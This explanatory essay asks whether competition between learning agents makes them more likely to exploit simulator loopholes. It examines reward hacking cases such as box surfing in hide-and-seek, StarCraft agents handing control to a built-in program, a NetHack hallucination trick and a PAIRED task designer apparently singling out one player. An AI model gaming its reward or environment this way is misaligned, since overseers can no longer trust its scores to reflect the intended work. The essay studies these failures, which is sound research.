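# Does competition between learning agents make them more likely to find environment loopholes?

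## Self-play, autocurricula and environment loopholes

Self-play trains a program at a game by having it practise against copies of itself, its own past versions, or partners that learn alongside it. Researchers have used it to train programs that match or beat the best humans at backgammon, Go and the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. In 2019 researchers at the AI company OpenAI described a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which the players, after a great deal of practice against each other, began to exploit faults in the simulator. Competition may have caused this, but any strong learning method might have found the same faults with enough practice, with or without an opponent. Telling these explanations apart requires clear definitions of "loophole" and "more likely", since each can mean several things.

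### Learning by playing

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In tic-tac-toe, for example, the agent's policy is the rule that links each possible board to a move. The environment is everything the agent acts on: the board, the code that enforces the rules and, from the agent's point of view, the opponent. When a game ends, the environment returns a reward, say 1 for a win and 0 for a draw or a loss. One complete game is an episode.

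A simple learning method keeps a table with an estimate, for every board, of the chance of winning from there. Unfinished boards start at 0.5. After a move, the method shifts the estimate for the earlier board a small fraction α of the way toward the estimate for the later one:

V(earlier) ← V(earlier) + α [V(later) − V(earlier)]

With α at 0.1, a board's value rises from 0.5 to 0.55 when it leads directly to a win (value 1). The agent usually picks the move with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries another at random because it would otherwise learn nothing about the moves it passes over. This rule raises the value of any move that tends to precede reward, whether or not the game's designer would have approved of it.

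Suppose the agent plays a frozen opponent, a fixed program that never blocks a diagonal. The agent soon wins along the diagonal every time and stops learning. In self-play, the agent plays a copy of itself, which is an adapting opponent because it also keeps learning during training. Once one side starts winning along the diagonal, the other loses until it learns to block. The first player then has to find another way to win, even though the rules haven't changed.

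*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) calls this process an autocurriculum. In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks that directs learning, and a researcher normally chooses it. In an autocurriculum, the learners create a sequence of challenges for one another by adapting. A challenge here means a change in how well a policy does relative to the alternatives. For example, the diagonal player meets a challenge when its opponent learns to block.

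Their example is a one-player game on a 19 × 19 grid, in which the aim is to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The best solution is to place stones all along the edge. Once a learner finds this solution, it has nothing more to learn from the game. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia. The board is the same in both games, so the extra difficulty comes from the other player.

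The hide-and-seek paper, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), gives the same reason for using competition. A single-agent task limits what an agent can learn, because the agent has little room to improve once it has solved the task. The paper reports as many as six rounds of strategy and counter-strategy between hiders and seekers.

An autocurriculum may not produce new challenges, though. In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy beats one other and loses to one other, so two players who keep adapting may cycle through the same three choices forever. Leibo and colleagues warn that self-play can fall into such a loop even in richer games if the agent forgets how to beat its older versions, which is why successful systems usually train against a wide set of past policies as well as the latest one. Players that cycle through familiar problems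 have no particular reason to explore untested parts of a simulator, where they might find loopholes.

### What counts as a loophole

An environment loophole is a state or action that the simulator or task software allows, that its designers did not intend, and that helps the agent reach its objective. Several other things can be mistaken for loopholes.

Environment loopholes are closely related to reward misspecification, in which the reward favours something other than what the designer wanted, even if the environment works as intended. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection about programs that breed candidate solutions and keep those that score best, includes two examples from the 1990s that show the difference. Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could walk, and scored them by their average speed over the ground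 during ten simulated seconds. He got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. The simulated physics was correct, since a tall falling body does move fast, but the score didn't require walking. Robert Feldt evolved controllers to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and scored them partly by how little stress they put on plane and pilot. That score was reasonable, but some controllers exploited a fault in the simulator. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed and rolled over to zero, and the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

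Lehman and colleagues classify the toppling creatures under "misspecified fitness functions" and the aircraft under "unintended debugging". *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel published eight years later that covers machine learning more widely, draws much the same distinction. It divides reward hacking (obtaining reward by an effective but unintended route) into exploiting the reward or score and exploiting weaknesses in the environment. Its practical test is how the designers would repair the problem. The reward was at fault if they would have to change what they reward, and the environment was at fault if they would have to fix a bug or enforce a rule they had left unstated. The paper calls the boundary "fuzzy", and one of its own cases shows why.

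The case comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge of 2019, a benchmark in which each learning agent controls one unit in a small battle. In early experiments the rewards rose steadily, and the researchers assumed that the agents were learning to fight. Instead, the agents were running out of the zone in which the benchmark software controlled them, and StarCraft's built-in program, which fought rather well, then took over the units. The researchers changed the boundary logic so that the built-in program could no longer step in, so Dharna and colleagues list the episode as an environmental weakness. They note that if the researchers had instead set a penalty for leaving the zone, it would have counted as the other kind of reward hacking. The benchmark existed to train agents to control army units. If someone had only wanted battles won, handing over to a competent program would have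 been a fine solution and not a loophole at all. The code and the behaviour are the same in each case, so the classification depends on the designers' purpose.

A weakness in an opponent's play is also different from a loophole in the environment. A tic-tac-toe player that never blocks a diagonal has a bad policy, and exploiting that is good play. The distinction is less clear when the opponent is a piece of software. In 1997 a class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry, which its author had evolved, began opening with a move extremely far away. The rival programs expanded their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. The tournament had a loophole if it was meant to test strategy at tic-tac-toe, but if it was meant to test robust programming, the rivals were weak players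 and deserved to lose. Strategy seems closer to what a teacher would want to test, though that is a judgement about the teacher's intentions.

Some strategies surprise everyone without breaking anything. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line, where convention allowed only the third or fourth, and the move helped to win the game. In 2017, the poker program Libratus sometimes bet around 10,000 dollars into a pot of one or two hundred dollars. Professionals had avoided such bets but have since adopted them. Nobody foresaw these plays, but no designer wanted to prevent them, so "did not intend" has to mean more than "did not think of". A usable test is whether the designers, on seeing the behaviour, would consider it a defect in the environment that the behaviour was possible. Some cases remain in dispute under this test, including box surfing,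 the best-known hide-and-seek exploit, in which seekers ride on top of a box over the hiders' walls.

### What "more likely" could mean

The claim that competition makes agents more likely to find loopholes has at least three readings, and for the same pair of training runs it can be true under one reading and false under another.

One reading concerns the rate per episode. Another concerns the state of affairs when training stops. A little arithmetic connects them. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the chance that a given loophole turns up in each successive episode, provided that it has not turned up earlier. The chance that the agent has come upon it by the end of N episodes is

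P(N) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent training alone has a constant one-in-a-million chance per episode of finding a loophole, and an agent with a rival has a two-in-a-million chance. After 100,000 episodes, the chances that they have found it are about 10% and 18%. After ten million, both exceed 99.99%, so rivalry has doubled the rate of discovery but made almost no difference to the finished agents. Agents can also have the same rate but different totals. If both have a one-in-a-million chance per episode, but the solitary agent stops at 100,000 episodes because it has solved its task while the competitors still have something to learn and continue to a million, the totals are about 10% and 63%. That whole gap comes from the length of training.

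Finally, the question could be about how many kinds of loophole agents find. An agent that finds one reliable exploit may use it in every later episode and never look for another. If an opponent learns to block that exploit, the agent may go on to find a second and a third. It would then have found more exploits than the unopposed agent, even though it spent less time exploiting them. Counting exploits also requires a rule for when two are the same, since one bug in collision handling can allow a dozen different tricks.

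Each reading needs a different comparison. For the rate per episode, the cleanest comparison trains some agents against an opponent that keeps adapting and others against a frozen one, with the same game, reward and learning method, and records over many runs how long the loophole takes to appear. Both groups face competition, so only the opponent's adaptation differs. The result may depend on when the opponent is frozen, because an agent has no reason to try anything unusual against a weak opponent, whereas a strong one may be beatable only through a loophole.

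Testing whether competition made agents more likely to have found a loophole by the end of training requires a control in which a single agent trains on a fixed task for as many episodes as the competitors did. The designers would set the problem that an opponent would otherwise have created, such as reaching a target behind a closed wall. If the lone agent also finds the loophole, the difficulty of the problem was enough, and the opponent was one of several ways to create that problem.

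The most important control for the number of kinds of loophole found is a novelty bonus, a form of intrinsic motivation in which designers reward a learner for novelty or surprise to make it explore. The bonus widens the range of what an agent tries without any rival, so it helps show whether competition does anything that variety alone does not. Baker and colleagues compared their hide-and-seek players with agents rewarded for reaching rarely visited states. These agents moved around and shifted boxes a good deal when visits were counted by box positions alone. Movement fell substantially, especially that of the boxes, when the count used more detailed descriptions of the scene. But the comparison measured movement, not loopholes. An agent rewarded only for novelty also has no shelter to break into, and so no use for most exploits. It may just collect novelty wherever it is easy to find.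 Dharna and colleagues recount how an agent playing Pokémon Red stayed in the starting town because the animated water and flowers kept earning it the bonus. A fair test would add the bonus to the ordinary reward of the fixed task.

### Discovery, payoff and persistence

A loophole can exist in a simulator for years without any agent using it. It becomes an established part of an agent's behaviour only if the agent discovers it, it yields a higher payoff than ordinary play, and nobody counters or patches it. These three conditions (discovery, payoff and persistence) can fail separately, and cases from Dharna and colleagues show the first two being met without a learning opponent.

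One loophole in NetHack, a dungeon game that researchers use to test learning agents, was hard to find. One task in the game is to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. In 2024 Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent with an extra reward for whatever a language model judged to look like progress, and it succeeded 40% of the time, far more often than earlier methods. The agent did this by staying on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mold and began to hallucinate, which in NetHack makes every monster on the screen change its appearance at random. Eventually a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, and the software recorded a success. Earlier algorithms trained in the same environment never found this loophole. The researchers guess that their agent found it because it explored more deeply and so met rarer game mechanics.

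Whether an agent keeps using a loophole depends on the rewards available. An OpenAI Minecraft agent from 2022 learned that clicking on a recipe and closing the inventory at the right instant made the item appear there without crafting it. The reward function counted the item as obtained, though the agent could not use it for anything. This habit kept the agent from learning to make even a wooden pickaxe. A version that had first trained on the opening minutes of human games, where people craft their basic tools properly, did not develop the habit. Dharna and colleagues take this to suggest that an agent which can already make real tools, and earn the larger rewards that follow, will treat the unusable item as a dead end, even though the bug is still there. This is plausible, but it is inferred from two training set-ups.

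Whether an exploit persists depends on how others respond to it. Designers who notice it can repair the software, as the StarCraft researchers did. In a competitive game, the opponent may counter it before the designers do, as when the hiders responded to box surfing by locking the boxes in place before the seekers could move. An adapting opponent therefore affects all three conditions, and not necessarily in the same direction. It may push an agent toward discovering a loophole, lower the payoff of ordinary play, and then close the loophole.

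There are three views on which of these effects dominates. The first is that competition drives agents toward loopholes, because an opponent that keeps defeating an agent's ordinary strategies forces it to try others. Leibo and colleagues call this process exploration by exploitation. The second is that any strong optimizer with enough practice finds the loopholes that increase its reward, with or without an opponent. The third is that competition can discourage loopholes, because an opponent that learns to counter or punish an exploit removes the benefit of using it.

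## The case that rivalry drives agents toward loopholes

The argument that competition leads agents to loopholes has four steps, which hide-and-seek illustrates well:

1. An opponent's counterstrategy lowers the value of play that used to work. Once hiders learn to shut themselves in, a seeker gains nothing by running around looking for them.
2. The learner follows reward toward behaviour it previously had no reason to try, such as climbing.
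3. Many rounds of this take both sides into situations that the designers never foresaw.
4. Some of those situations expose a flaw in the simulator, and agents that profit from the flaw keep using it.

Leibo and colleagues argued for the first three steps in their paper on autocurricula, but they were explaining innovation in general, from photosynthesis to chess, rather than software faults. The last step comes from studies of particular training runs. Baker and colleagues write that their agents were "very skilled at exploiting small inaccuracies" in the environment's design. Dharna and colleagues describe the same experiment as one in which the drive to win led agents to find weaknesses in the simulated physics. Any of the steps can fail even if the earlier ones hold.

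### When a loophole pays

The return of an episode is the sum of the rewards that an agent collects in it. The payoff of a loophole is

payoff = return from using the loophole − return from the best ordinary play

where both returns are against the agent's current opponent. The same loophole can therefore be worth a great deal against one opponent and less than nothing against another.

An episode of Baker and colleagues' game lasts 240 time steps. The first 96 are a preparation period in which the seekers cannot move and no agent gets a reward. In each of the other 144 steps, the seekers get +1 if they can see any hider and −1 if all the hiders are out of sight, and the hiders get the opposite.

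Suppose the hiders have sealed themselves inside a fort that a seeker can't enter through ordinary play. A seeker that plays normally scores −144. Suppose also that a loophole gets it inside after 60 scored steps, and the hiders then stay in view. (This entry time and the others below are invented.) The seeker loses 60 points and then gains 84, for a total of +24, so the loophole raises its score by 24 − (−144) = 168 points.

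If the hiders are instead in the open, an ordinary search finds them after 20 steps and scores −20 + 124 = +104. The loophole still takes 60 steps and scores +24, so its payoff is 24 − 104 = −80. In general, a seeker that first sees the hiders after t steps and keeps them in view scores 144 − 2t, so the loophole's payoff is twice the number of steps it saves, or minus twice the number it adds.

A seeker may have to commit to one plan before it knows what the hiders have done. If the hiders seal the fort in a share q of episodes and stand in the open in the rest, using the loophole yields an average of 168q − 80(1 − q) = 248q − 80 points per episode, which is positive once q exceeds about 0.32. While the hiders are still unskilled and seal the fort in 10% of episodes, the loophole loses about 55 points per episode on average. When they seal it in 90% of episodes, it gains about 143. The hiders'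 learning therefore makes the loophole worth using, even though the simulator hasn't changed.

This partly supports the first step of the argument. A frozen team of hiders that always built a sealed fort would give the loophole the same payoff of 168, because the payoff depends on how well the opponent plays now, regardless of whether it learned to play that way during training or came with the environment.

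The formula compares a loophole with the best ordinary play available, which the agent may not have learned yet. If a seeker could use a ramp to climb into the fort after 40 steps, it would score +64, and the loophole's payoff would be −40. But a seeker that has never learned to use ramps will adopt the loophole anyway, because it scores +24 with the loophole and −144 without it. The Minecraft agent that clicked for useless items before it could make real tools may have been in this position. An opponent that defeats an agent's habits before the agent has learned better ordinary play might therefore lead it to adopt exploits that a more skilled agent would pass over.

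### Exploration by exploitation

An agent must find a loophole before it can gain reward from it, so the argument also needs an explanation of how rivalry helps agents find loopholes. Random experiments usually reduce an agent's reward. Leibo and colleagues describe exploration by exploitation, in which an agent always does what it currently estimates to be best but still reaches new states because its opponent keeps changing what is best.

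The table of estimates from the tic-tac-toe example shows how this can work. Suppose the estimate for playing along the diagonal has climbed to 0.9, and the opponent then learns to block, so that every game through that move ends in a loss (value 0). With α at 0.1, each loss lowers the estimate by a tenth of its value, to 0.81, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.53 and then 0.48. Moves the agent has never tried are still at their starting value of 0.5. After six losses, one of these untried moves has the highest estimate, and the agent plays it without any random exploration or novelty bonus.

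This result depends heavily on the starting value of untried moves. If they had started at 0, the agent would have kept losing along the diagonal, because an estimate that shrinks by a tenth each time never quite reaches zero. In larger games, a neural network makes the estimates, and its estimate for a new situation may be too high or too low for arbitrary reasons. When the estimated value of known play falls, the agent has a reason to leave it, but where it goes next depends on which alternatives happen to have the highest estimates.

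An adapting opponent can help by raising the difficulty gradually. *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat et al., 2018) gives the example of a program meant to defeat a human grandmaster. If it trained only against the grandmaster, it would never win a game and would have no reward to learn from. Against a copy of itself, it wins about half the time from the start, and it must then correct in itself each habit it learns to exploit in the copy. Similarly, a seeker that faced expert fort-builders in its first episode would have no reward to learn from, while one that improves alongside its hiders has at least learned to move, chase and handle objects by the time the fort closes.

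Against a sealed fort, every ordinary plan scores −144, whether the seeker was about to find the loophole or was stuck in a corner, so the reward doesn't guide the seeker until it is inside. But the seeker also loses nothing by trying something odd, whereas against exposed hiders it loses two points for each step it wastes that way (−1 instead of +1). Rivalry may therefore help an agent discover a loophole by removing the penalty for strange behaviour, even where it cannot point the agent in the right direction. Undirected search is slow, which fits Baker and colleagues' report that hide-and-seek agents needed an enormous amount of practice, probably because the reward is not directly aligned with the behaviour that eventually earns it.

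The autocurricula paper also distinguishes between learning what to do, such as getting into the fort, and learning how to do it with the basic actions available, such as pushing, gripping and turning. When the opponent changes strategy, the learner gets a new goal and has to find a new sequence of basic actions to reach it. Simulator faults mostly concern the basic actions, such as what happens when an agent pushes while it grips, or when two objects meet at a corner. Each new goal makes the learner try combinations of basic actions again, which is probably the most plausible way for strategic rivalry to lead agents to bugs in physics code.

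The change doesn't have to come from a rival. Leibo and colleagues define a challenge broadly enough to include a species reaching an empty island, where foraging methods that failed in a crowd now work. A researcher who keeps repairing an environment can have much the same effect as an opponent. In one case from Lehman and colleagues, Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves and evolve inside a computer, from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system tested the mutant in isolation and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then rose, because the test always used the same inputs and organisms had evolved that stopped replicating when those inputs appeared. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Organisms next evolved that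 only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication, so some passed the test and replicated faster afterwards. He finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

After each repair, one evasion stopped helping the organisms, and selection then favoured another. This is the pattern we would expect if the argument were right, except that a researcher took the opponent's role. The organisms also competed with one another, so the case does not separate the effects of rivalry from those of the repairs, but the new evasions followed Ofria's changes to the test rather than changes in a rival.

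### Clams in a crowd

*Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* offers the most direct comparison between pressure from other agents and solitary exploration. The name refers to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that populations grow when incomes rise. In the algorithm, all members of a species share one neural network, and each episode distributes 960 of them across islands, which are separate copies of the same game. If members of the species do well on an island, the algorithm tends to send more of them there in later episodes. The island then becomes more crowded, and a strategy that worked with only a few agents there may stop working.

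The game, called Clamity, has an obvious bad solution. Each agent begins as a larva that can swim around a grid of 36 × 60 cells but sees only the 15 × 15 window centred on itself. It can settle at any time. It then becomes an adult clam, stays in place for the rest of the 250-step episode, grows a shell, and earns reward by filtering food at a rate that depends on the shell's size. Some patches of extra nutrients lie more than ten steps from the starting area. The best plan is to swim quickly to a patch and settle there.

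A lone learner has little chance of finding this out. If it settles at step t, away from any patch, it earns roughly (250 − t) times its reward per step. Settling one step earlier always earns a little more, so learning pushes the agent toward settling on the first step. To find a patch, it would have to give up more than ten steps of reward and swim in one direction for several of them while nothing in its window changed.

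Other clams change this calculation. All the larvae start close together in the middle of the map, and a clam whose shell touches another's filters no food. An agent that settles immediately in a crowd may get no food, so it does better by swimming a little further out than its neighbours, who learn to do the same. If the population is large enough, this spreading eventually brings some of them to the nutrient patches.

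Leibo and colleagues compared this with two kinds of solitary training. In the first, they put a single agent on each of 32 islands, with the same network and settings as the crowded agents. It immediately settled on one behavior and never learned a better one. In the second, they added a curiosity module, a form of intrinsic motivation that rewards an agent for observations it failed to predict. That agent occasionally found the patches, especially early in training, but too rarely to show up in a smoothed curve of its rewards. The crowded agents learned to swim to the patches and kept doing so.

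Two features of the design make the result more convincing. The researchers scored every method on an island with a single inhabitant, so the agents trained in crowds had to find the patches without competitors present. The curves also measure training in network updates, each of which used a batch of the same size, so more practice alone doesn't explain the difference.

The researchers then tried islands with a constant population of 32, roughly where the best islands' populations had levelled off. These agents also found the patches, though apparently less consistently, and their scores later fell back to those of an agent that settles at once. So agents could discover the patches in a crowd of fixed size, but the changing population seemed to help them keep what they had found. No run used neighbours that had stopped learning, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the neighbours'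 learning from the effect of crowding.

The result supports only the claims about falling payoffs and new behaviour. It does not show that competition leads agents to loopholes, because the nutrient patches were the intended solution. Crowding helped agents find the patches because it drove them outward, where the patches happened to be. If the extra food had instead gone to clams that turned around three times before settling, crowding would have done little to reveal it. Competition makes a simulator fault easier to find only if it pushes agents toward that fault.

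The curiosity module was among the best methods of its kind in 2018, and single-agent exploration methods have improved since. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2024 NetHack agent that found a hallucination loophole without a learning rival.

### The distant move in five-in-a-row

In the 1997 five-in-a-row tournament, an agent won a competitive game through a software fault, by opening with a move so distant that its rivals crashed. Lehman and colleagues explain that its author had built on a method for evolving neural networks that play Othello. The network took the position as input and returned the coordinates of its move. Some of its units used an exponential function so that it could choose squares over a very wide range on an unlimited board. Raising the input of the standard exponential function from 5 to 20 raises its output from about 148 to about 485 million, so a fairly small mutation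 could place a stone absurdly far away. Networks that opened this way won many games.

The loophole was easy to find because of how the author had encoded the moves, but its benefit came from the rival programs. Most of the other students had submitted conventional search programs, which look ahead through possible moves and choose the most promising. These programs respond to the position on the board, but nothing in the account suggests that they learned or changed between games, so for this question they were probably frozen opponents.

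This weakens the case as support for the argument. There is no sign that a counterstrategy had made ordinary play less valuable, and no series of rounds led up to the exploit. An evolving player facing a fixed set of programs found a move that beat them, as an optimizer might on any fixed task. The exploit still depended on having opponents, because the fault lay in how their programs stored the board, and placing a distant stone would gain nothing without a rival. Competition added more software that could fail and let the player win when it did.

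Competitive training can also introduce exploitable flaws into the reward. Dharna and colleagues report one from PAIRED, a 2020 method in which one agent designs tasks for two others, the protagonist and the antagonist. The designer earns more when the antagonist, its partner, does well on a task and the protagonist does badly. This is meant to produce tasks that are hard for the protagonist but solvable. In a robotics version, the designer chose the physical forces that acted on the robot as it moved. It appeared to tell the two players apart and apply stronger forces to the protagonist, which widened the gap in their scores without teaching the protagonist anything. The researchers never fully worked out how it told them apart. Dharna and colleagues class this as a fault in the reward, so it is not an environment loophole, but a single agent on a fixed task would have had no partner to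 collude with.

### New behaviour without a flaw

Competition can lead agents to strategies their designers didn't foresee without leading them to loopholes. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program, learned through 40 days of self-play. It rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them for its own variations, which leading players now study. But Go has few rules, and a program can enforce them exactly, so AlphaGo Zero had little to exploit apart from its opponent's mistakes.

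Simulated physics is different because the software only approximates how objects touch, slide and push. Baker and colleagues expected their game to end when the hiders learned to lock away the ramps, and were surprised when the seekers then learned to surf on boxes. Both programs did things people had not foreseen. The difference in what they found seems to depend at least as much on how many faults each environment contained as on how strongly the agents competed.

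*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of changing opponents more directly. It used Core War, a game from 1984 in which small programs called warriors share a simulated computer's memory and try to make one another crash. A language model (GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025) wrote the warriors and proposed changes to them, and an evolutionary search kept the better ones. In the simplest version, each search produced a warrior to beat one fixed opponent. Between them, these warriors could beat or tie 96.3% of 294 warriors written by people, but each had specialized in its one opponent, and the average warrior beat or tied only 27.9%.

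In the full version, the search ran for many rounds, and each new warrior had to beat the champions of earlier rounds. Those champions stayed frozen, so the opposition changed only between rounds. Over 96 runs, the warriors steadily improved against human-written opponents they had never met. Changing the opposition produced more capable programs, as the first three steps of the argument would suggest. The paper reports no warrior that won through a fault in the simulator. This may partly reflect the choice of game, because crashing a rival program, which was an exploit in the five-in-a-row tournament, is the object of Core War.

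The same runs also count against the idea that rivalry makes agents explore more widely. As the rounds went on, warriors from separate runs performed more alike, although their code stayed as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues describe this convergence as weak and visible only across many runs. Still, a search that tends toward one all-purpose style of play does not obviously cover more of the places where faults might be.

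Two agents that learn together can also narrow each other's play. In *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), a study of failures in competitive training, an agent won 73.5% of its games against a randomly acting opponent after 8,000 episodes of self-play, but only 21.6% after 12,000. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% throughout, so the decline didn't show in those games. The paper attributes the decline to each agent specializing in beating the other and losing the ability to handle anything else. This is evidence from one game, and a poor record against random play does not prove that the agents were trying fewer things. Two specialists might even push each other into unusual simulator states that a more general player would never reach. But the result does show that training against an opponent that keeps adapting doesn't necessarily broaden an agent's skills.

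Leibo and colleagues warn that an autocurriculum may only cycle through the same few strategies, though agents may carry them out differently each time. They don't find this variation reassuring, because the underlying challenges repeat and innovation stalls. The variation may matter more for finding loopholes. A seeker that returns to climbing for the tenth time has learned nothing new about strategy, but it may climb slightly differently, which could expose a fault in the collision code that didn't appear in the first nine attempts.

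## The case that any strong optimizer finds loopholes

On the second view, a loophole is one of the high-scoring behaviours that an imperfect environment happens to contain, and a strong enough search will eventually reach it. An agent that climbs ten times in slightly different ways may hit a fault in the collision code, whether or not it has an opponent. An opponent can push an agent to search, but so can a hard fixed task, a novelty bonus, or a tester who keeps changing the reward.

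If this view is right, agents should also find loopholes when nothing else in the environment is learning. They have done so since long before the hide-and-seek experiment.

### Exploits with no rival

Karl Sims, whose toppling creatures exploited a badly chosen score, also tried to evolve creatures that swim. This time the flaw was in the simulator, which used Euler's method to calculate movement. The method assumes that the forces at one instant stay the same for a short time step, which is accurate enough for slow movements but lets errors build up in fast ones. Lehman and colleagues recount that some creatures learned to twitch small body parts quickly, which gave them "free energy" and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

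A simulated weight on a spring shows how numerical error can create energy. Let ω be the spring's natural frequency in radians per second and h the length of a time step in seconds. A real spring without friction keeps the same energy forever, but the simplest form of Euler's method multiplies its energy by 1 + (ωh)² at every step. If ωh is 0.01, the energy grows by about 1% over 100 steps, too little to notice. If the spring swings thirty times faster, ωh is 0.3 and the energy grows more than 5,000-fold over the same 100 steps. Sims's creatures were more complicated, but the same kind of error made fast twitching advantageous, and selection for swimming was enough to favour it.

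Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots to move across the ground. To save computation, their simulator took longer time steps for robots made of fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which in effect made the simulator less accurate. The steps were then so long that a robot's lowest cells sank into the ground before the software detected the contact. The force that corrected the error pushed the robot back up, and it moved across the floor by vibrating.

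A team at the University of Freiburg used an evolutionary method to maximize the score in the Atari game Q\*bert. One agent found that if it completed the first level in a particular sequence, the game failed to move on and awarded a huge number of points. The best known score rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, hadn't known of the bug.

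The closest match to hide-and-seek comes from NERO, a 2005 video game in which players train a team of robots. Players were encouraged to put up walls so that the robots would learn to go around them. During development, the robots consistently evolved a wiggle that took them straight up the walls because of a little-known bug in the game engine. Box surfing in hide-and-seek also uses faulty physics to get an agent over a wall. But the NERO robots climbed a fixed wall placed by a person, not one built by an opposing team.

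The humanoid that moved without using its feet is a less clear case. In most walking tasks, the simulation restarts when the robot's torso drops below a set height. In 2024 Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed this rule and searched for many different gaits, covering every possible value for the share of time each foot touches the ground. They had assumed this share could not reach zero. The robot fell over at once and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air and keeping each foot off the ground almost all the time.

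Dharna and colleagues list this under environmental weaknesses. Lehman and colleagues describe an almost identical case, a six-legged robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows, but list it among legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations. Lehman's label seems to fit both robots better. Batra's team had deliberately removed the rule to see what would happen, and nothing in the account suggests the physics was wrong. The case does show that a demand for variety can lead a search to behaviour its designers thought impossible, even without a rival.

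### A controller inside a learned game

People wrote the simulators in all of these cases, but in *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent in an environment that was itself a neural network. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play in a level of the video game Doom, where monsters shoot fireballs and the player tries to survive for up to 2,100 time steps. They then trained networks to compress each frame and to predict what would come next, including whether the player would die. An evolutionary search adjusted a controller with only 1,088 parameters to survive as long as possible in this learned model instead of the real game.

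In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing in some episodes. When a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish. Neither is possible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why these exploits were easy to find. The model's predictions were unreliable in situations unlike those it had trained on, and the controller could enter them. The controller could also read the model's internal state, which is like letting a player see the game engine's memory.

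To make the model harder to exploit, they raised its "temperature", a setting that controls how random its predictions are. The table gives the average number of steps survived.

| Temperature | In the learned model | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that acted at random in the real game survived for 210 steps, so the controllers with almost perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful. The top row is weaker evidence for the second view than it seems, because at that temperature the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Almost any controller would have scored well, so the result shows how broken the environment was and little about the search. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence, because the controller had to move in a particular way to produce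 them.

### Why an imperfect environment may be enough

Ha and Schmidhuber argued that a learned model will be exploitable because it only approximates the game. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns this into a mathematical claim. Let J(π) be the average return of a policy π in the true environment, and J′(π) its average return in the imperfect copy. The copy is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

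J(π) > J(π′) and J′(π′) > J′(π)

A fault in the simulator can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose, with invented scores, that in the world its designers had in mind, a seeker would earn 60 points by searching patiently and 10 by pushing into a corner. If a fault in the simulator lets the seeker slip through the corner and earn 90, pushing into the corner becomes the higher-scoring policy.

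The paper proves that such reversals are very hard to avoid. If a policy may depend on the time step as well as the situation, a reversal exists whenever any policies are ordered differently in the two environments, except when every policy does equally well in one of them. A similar result holds for large sets of simpler policies. Limiting the agent to a short list of policies does not guarantee safety in general. A short horizon does help, because small errors have less time to add up, and the paper derives a length of time within which any reversal stays below a chosen size.

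None of this requires an opponent. The paper notes that the danger comes from the optimizer itself as well as from outside adversaries. But the theorems only prove that a reversal exists. This supports a claim about payoff, that there is almost always a loophole to find. The theorems do not show that a learner will discover it or how many episodes that would take, and the reversed pair may not include any policy that a good learner would end up using.

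### Searching for faults on purpose

Game studios want to find bugs before their customers do, and some have used learning agents to look for them. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes a 2019 system called Wuji that combined evolutionary search with reinforcement learning to both progress through a game and explore it. In tests that included two commercial combat games, Wuji found three new bugs that the developers confirmed.

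Agents can also be trained on a curiosity reward alone. Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe a test at the games company Electronic Arts. They built a map 500 metres on each side, with jumps, lifts and walls to climb, and planted known bugs in it, such as a stretch of wall that agents could walk through. They then trained 320 agents there in parallel. A place counted as new if it was more than five metres from everywhere any agent had already been. Reaching a new place earned an agent about 0.5 points, and the reward for returning there fell steadily to zero by the 500th visit. Each episode lasted a minute of game time, and later episodes tended to start from places that agents had rarely visited.

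The curious agents covered about 90% of the map in roughly 24 hours. Agents that acted at random but chose starting points by the same rule reached only the easily accessible areas. The curious agents also got into places that should have been closed to players, and left the map through the planted gap in the wall.

The result supports the second view, since these agents had no opponent and no goal beyond novelty. It also shows that the definition of novelty matters a lot. The reward tracked only an agent's position, so an agent that stood still and tried an odd combination of jumps and turns would have earned less and less. Rewarding new positions is good for finding holes in walls, but it could easily miss physics faults that depend on how two objects touch. A second agent can also help, even without competition. The same survey reports a 2025 system in which two cooperating curious agents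 covered more of a 3D game than a single agent did.

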